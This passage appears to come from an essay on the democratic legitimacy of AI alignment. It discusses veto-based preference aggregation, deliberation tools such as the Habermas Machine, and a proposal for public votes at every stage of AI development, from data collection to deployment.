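Dong and colleagues assume that a collective decision is legitimate if it represents and respects the input of the people it affects. Critics think this leaves out too much. People often accept a decision they dislike because they could argue against it beforehand, someone has to answer for it, and they can try to change it later. A company that surveys 1,000 people on questions of its own choosing offers them none of this, however fair its counting method. OpenAI has a related worry that people may find its own process hard to follow because many parts are automated.

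One answer is to combine voting with discussion, as the Habermas Machine does on a small scale by letting members criticise a draft before the group settles on it. Another is to make the counting easier to check. Dong and colleagues require that whenever their veto rules exclude an option, there must be an identifiable group of voters whose objections were enough to block it. People who disagree with the result then know whose objection to discuss, whereas ordinary RLHF gives them no comparable information.

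Bachmann and colleagues respond by widening what people vote on. They argue that public input shouldn't be limited to the final stage of training, because developers make decisions that affect other people much earlier:

- whether to build a system for this purpose at all
- which data to collect and who labels them
- what kind of model to use, which affects energy use and how easily people can understand its decisions
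- what the training should reward
- how the system behaves once people are using it.

They match these decisions to problems that social choice theorists have studied. Choosing a few options out of many is a committee election. Dividing training data between sources resembles *portioning*, or splitting a fixed total into shares. Combining labels for questions that have a correct answer is *epistemic voting*, where each vote is evidence about a fact.

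This answers part of the objection, because people who can vote on whether a hospital should use an algorithm to rank patients no longer have to accept the project and argue only about its settings. But Bachmann and colleagues say that democratic governance can't be reduced to combining preferences, and that most people would need discussion and expert advice, or an organisation to represent them, before they could judge a question such as which type of model to use.

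The proposal has not been tried, and it would be expensive because every stage needs its own voters, options and rule. Some groups should probably count for more at some stages, as the food charity's participants decided for themselves. Bachmann and colleagues want these weights set democratically too, for instance by a council that takes expert advice. Somebody would still have to appoint the council, and at present only the developer or a government could enforce its decisions.
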